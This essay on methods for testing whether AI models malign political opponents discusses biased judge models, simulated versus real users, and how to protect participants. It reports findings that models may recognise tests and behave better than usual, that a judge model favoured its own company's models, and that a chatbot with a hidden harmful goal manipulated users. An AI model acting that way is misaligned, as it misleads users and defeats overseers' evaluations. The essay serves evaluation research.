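A model that judges other models' replies may also have a partisan bias. Research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as leaning left. A slant in a model's answers doesn't prove that it judges other models unfairly, but it is a good reason to check. Researchers could give the judge each reply twice, the second time with the party names swapped, and count how often the verdict changes.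 This would work best with invented politicians, because an accusation that is true of a real Democrat may be false of a real Republican.

A judge model may also favour models from its own company. In Kran and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini was more lenient than the other two judges about Gemini models that promoted their own brand. Using judges from several companies helps, but they may apply the rules differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was neutral and helpful in tone but didn't do what the user had asked. A panel of Democrats and Republicans should label a sample of replies for hostility, and the researchers should publish how often the two groups disagree.

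### Simulated users and suspicious models

Simulated users make the profile test inexpensive to run, but they are a poor substitute for people in the experiment with matched appeals. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from a chatbot. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the rest changed a lot early on and then went partway back. Language models playing users did not reproduce these patterns. A deliberately naive persuader changed their opinions too easily, and switching to another kind of simulated user changed which leading models looked most persuasive.

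Moore and colleagues built a better simulator that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. A judge model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated users. But the judge was also a language model, and it rated arguments about subjects such as social media, so the simulator may not predict how resentful partisans react.

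Even the profile test needs some conversations with real people, since DeepMind's model used manipulative cues far more often with simulated users than with people. Evaluators could reasonably screen many models with simulated users first, then repeat the test with a few hundred volunteers for any model that looks suspicious. Kowal and colleagues also found that attempts to persuade became less frequent as simulated conversations went on, so a rate measured over the first three exchanges shouldn't be used as an estimate for a long conversation.

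Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Some tests are easy to recognize. In one comparison, Kowal and colleagues told the model that "this is a research study on persuasion". A user profile with one conspicuous line about hating the other party would be nearly as obvious. Evaluators could put that line among twenty ordinary details, or have the user reveal the hostility halfway through a conversation about something else.

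Real conversations provide a check because they contain no test for the model to recognise. OpenAI has already applied its bias grader to a sample of ChatGPT traffic. A developer could do the same with a judge that detects maligning, and compare users who had expressed hostility with users who hadn't. The two groups would differ in many other ways, so this comparison couldn't replace the profile test. But if a model maligned opponents often in real use and almost never in the laboratory, the developer would have reason to distrust the laboratory result.

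### Protecting participants

The experiment with matched appeals could leave some participants more hostile, so they need to know roughly what they are agreeing to. Kowal and colleagues point to the severe ethical concerns raised by an undisclosed persuasion study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. Participants in a spite experiment should learn in advance that they may read one-sided and unpleasant political messages, even if the researchers can't explain the purpose until the end. Those who might lose 30 cents should also agree beforehand that another participant can reduce their bonus.

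Smith, Eslami and colleagues argue in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) that studies of manipulation should choose tasks that cause no lasting harm. For a test of spite, that means using small sums of money and dull subjects such as road repairs, and not mentioning violence or anyone's race or religion. Such mild messages may understate what a ruthless propagandist could achieve, so a null result would not prove that spite is harmless.

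DeepMind debriefed its participants with a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz. An explanation may correct a false belief without removing a feeling, so researchers should measure warmth toward the other party after the debriefing and again a week later. They should stop the study if the harm group stays colder than the control group by more than a limit set beforehand. Anyone who signed the petition should be able to withdraw their name after learning why they saw that message.

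Smith and colleagues also tested warnings that might improve the debriefing. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some participants saw on-screen warnings that named each manipulative tactic as it appeared and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less toward the chatbot's goal than those of participants without warnings. Live warnings would spoil the main comparison in a spite experiment, but researchers could mark up the message each participant had read, show it to them at the end, and check whether this works better than a standard explanation.

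If researchers published hostile appeals along with their success rates, campaigns could copy the most effective ones. Researchers can instead publish the type of each appeal, its length and intensity ratings, and the results, and share the wording only with others who want to repeat the study. They also don't need to find the most effective hostile message, because a moderately effective one is enough to show whether offering harm works better than offering a benefit.
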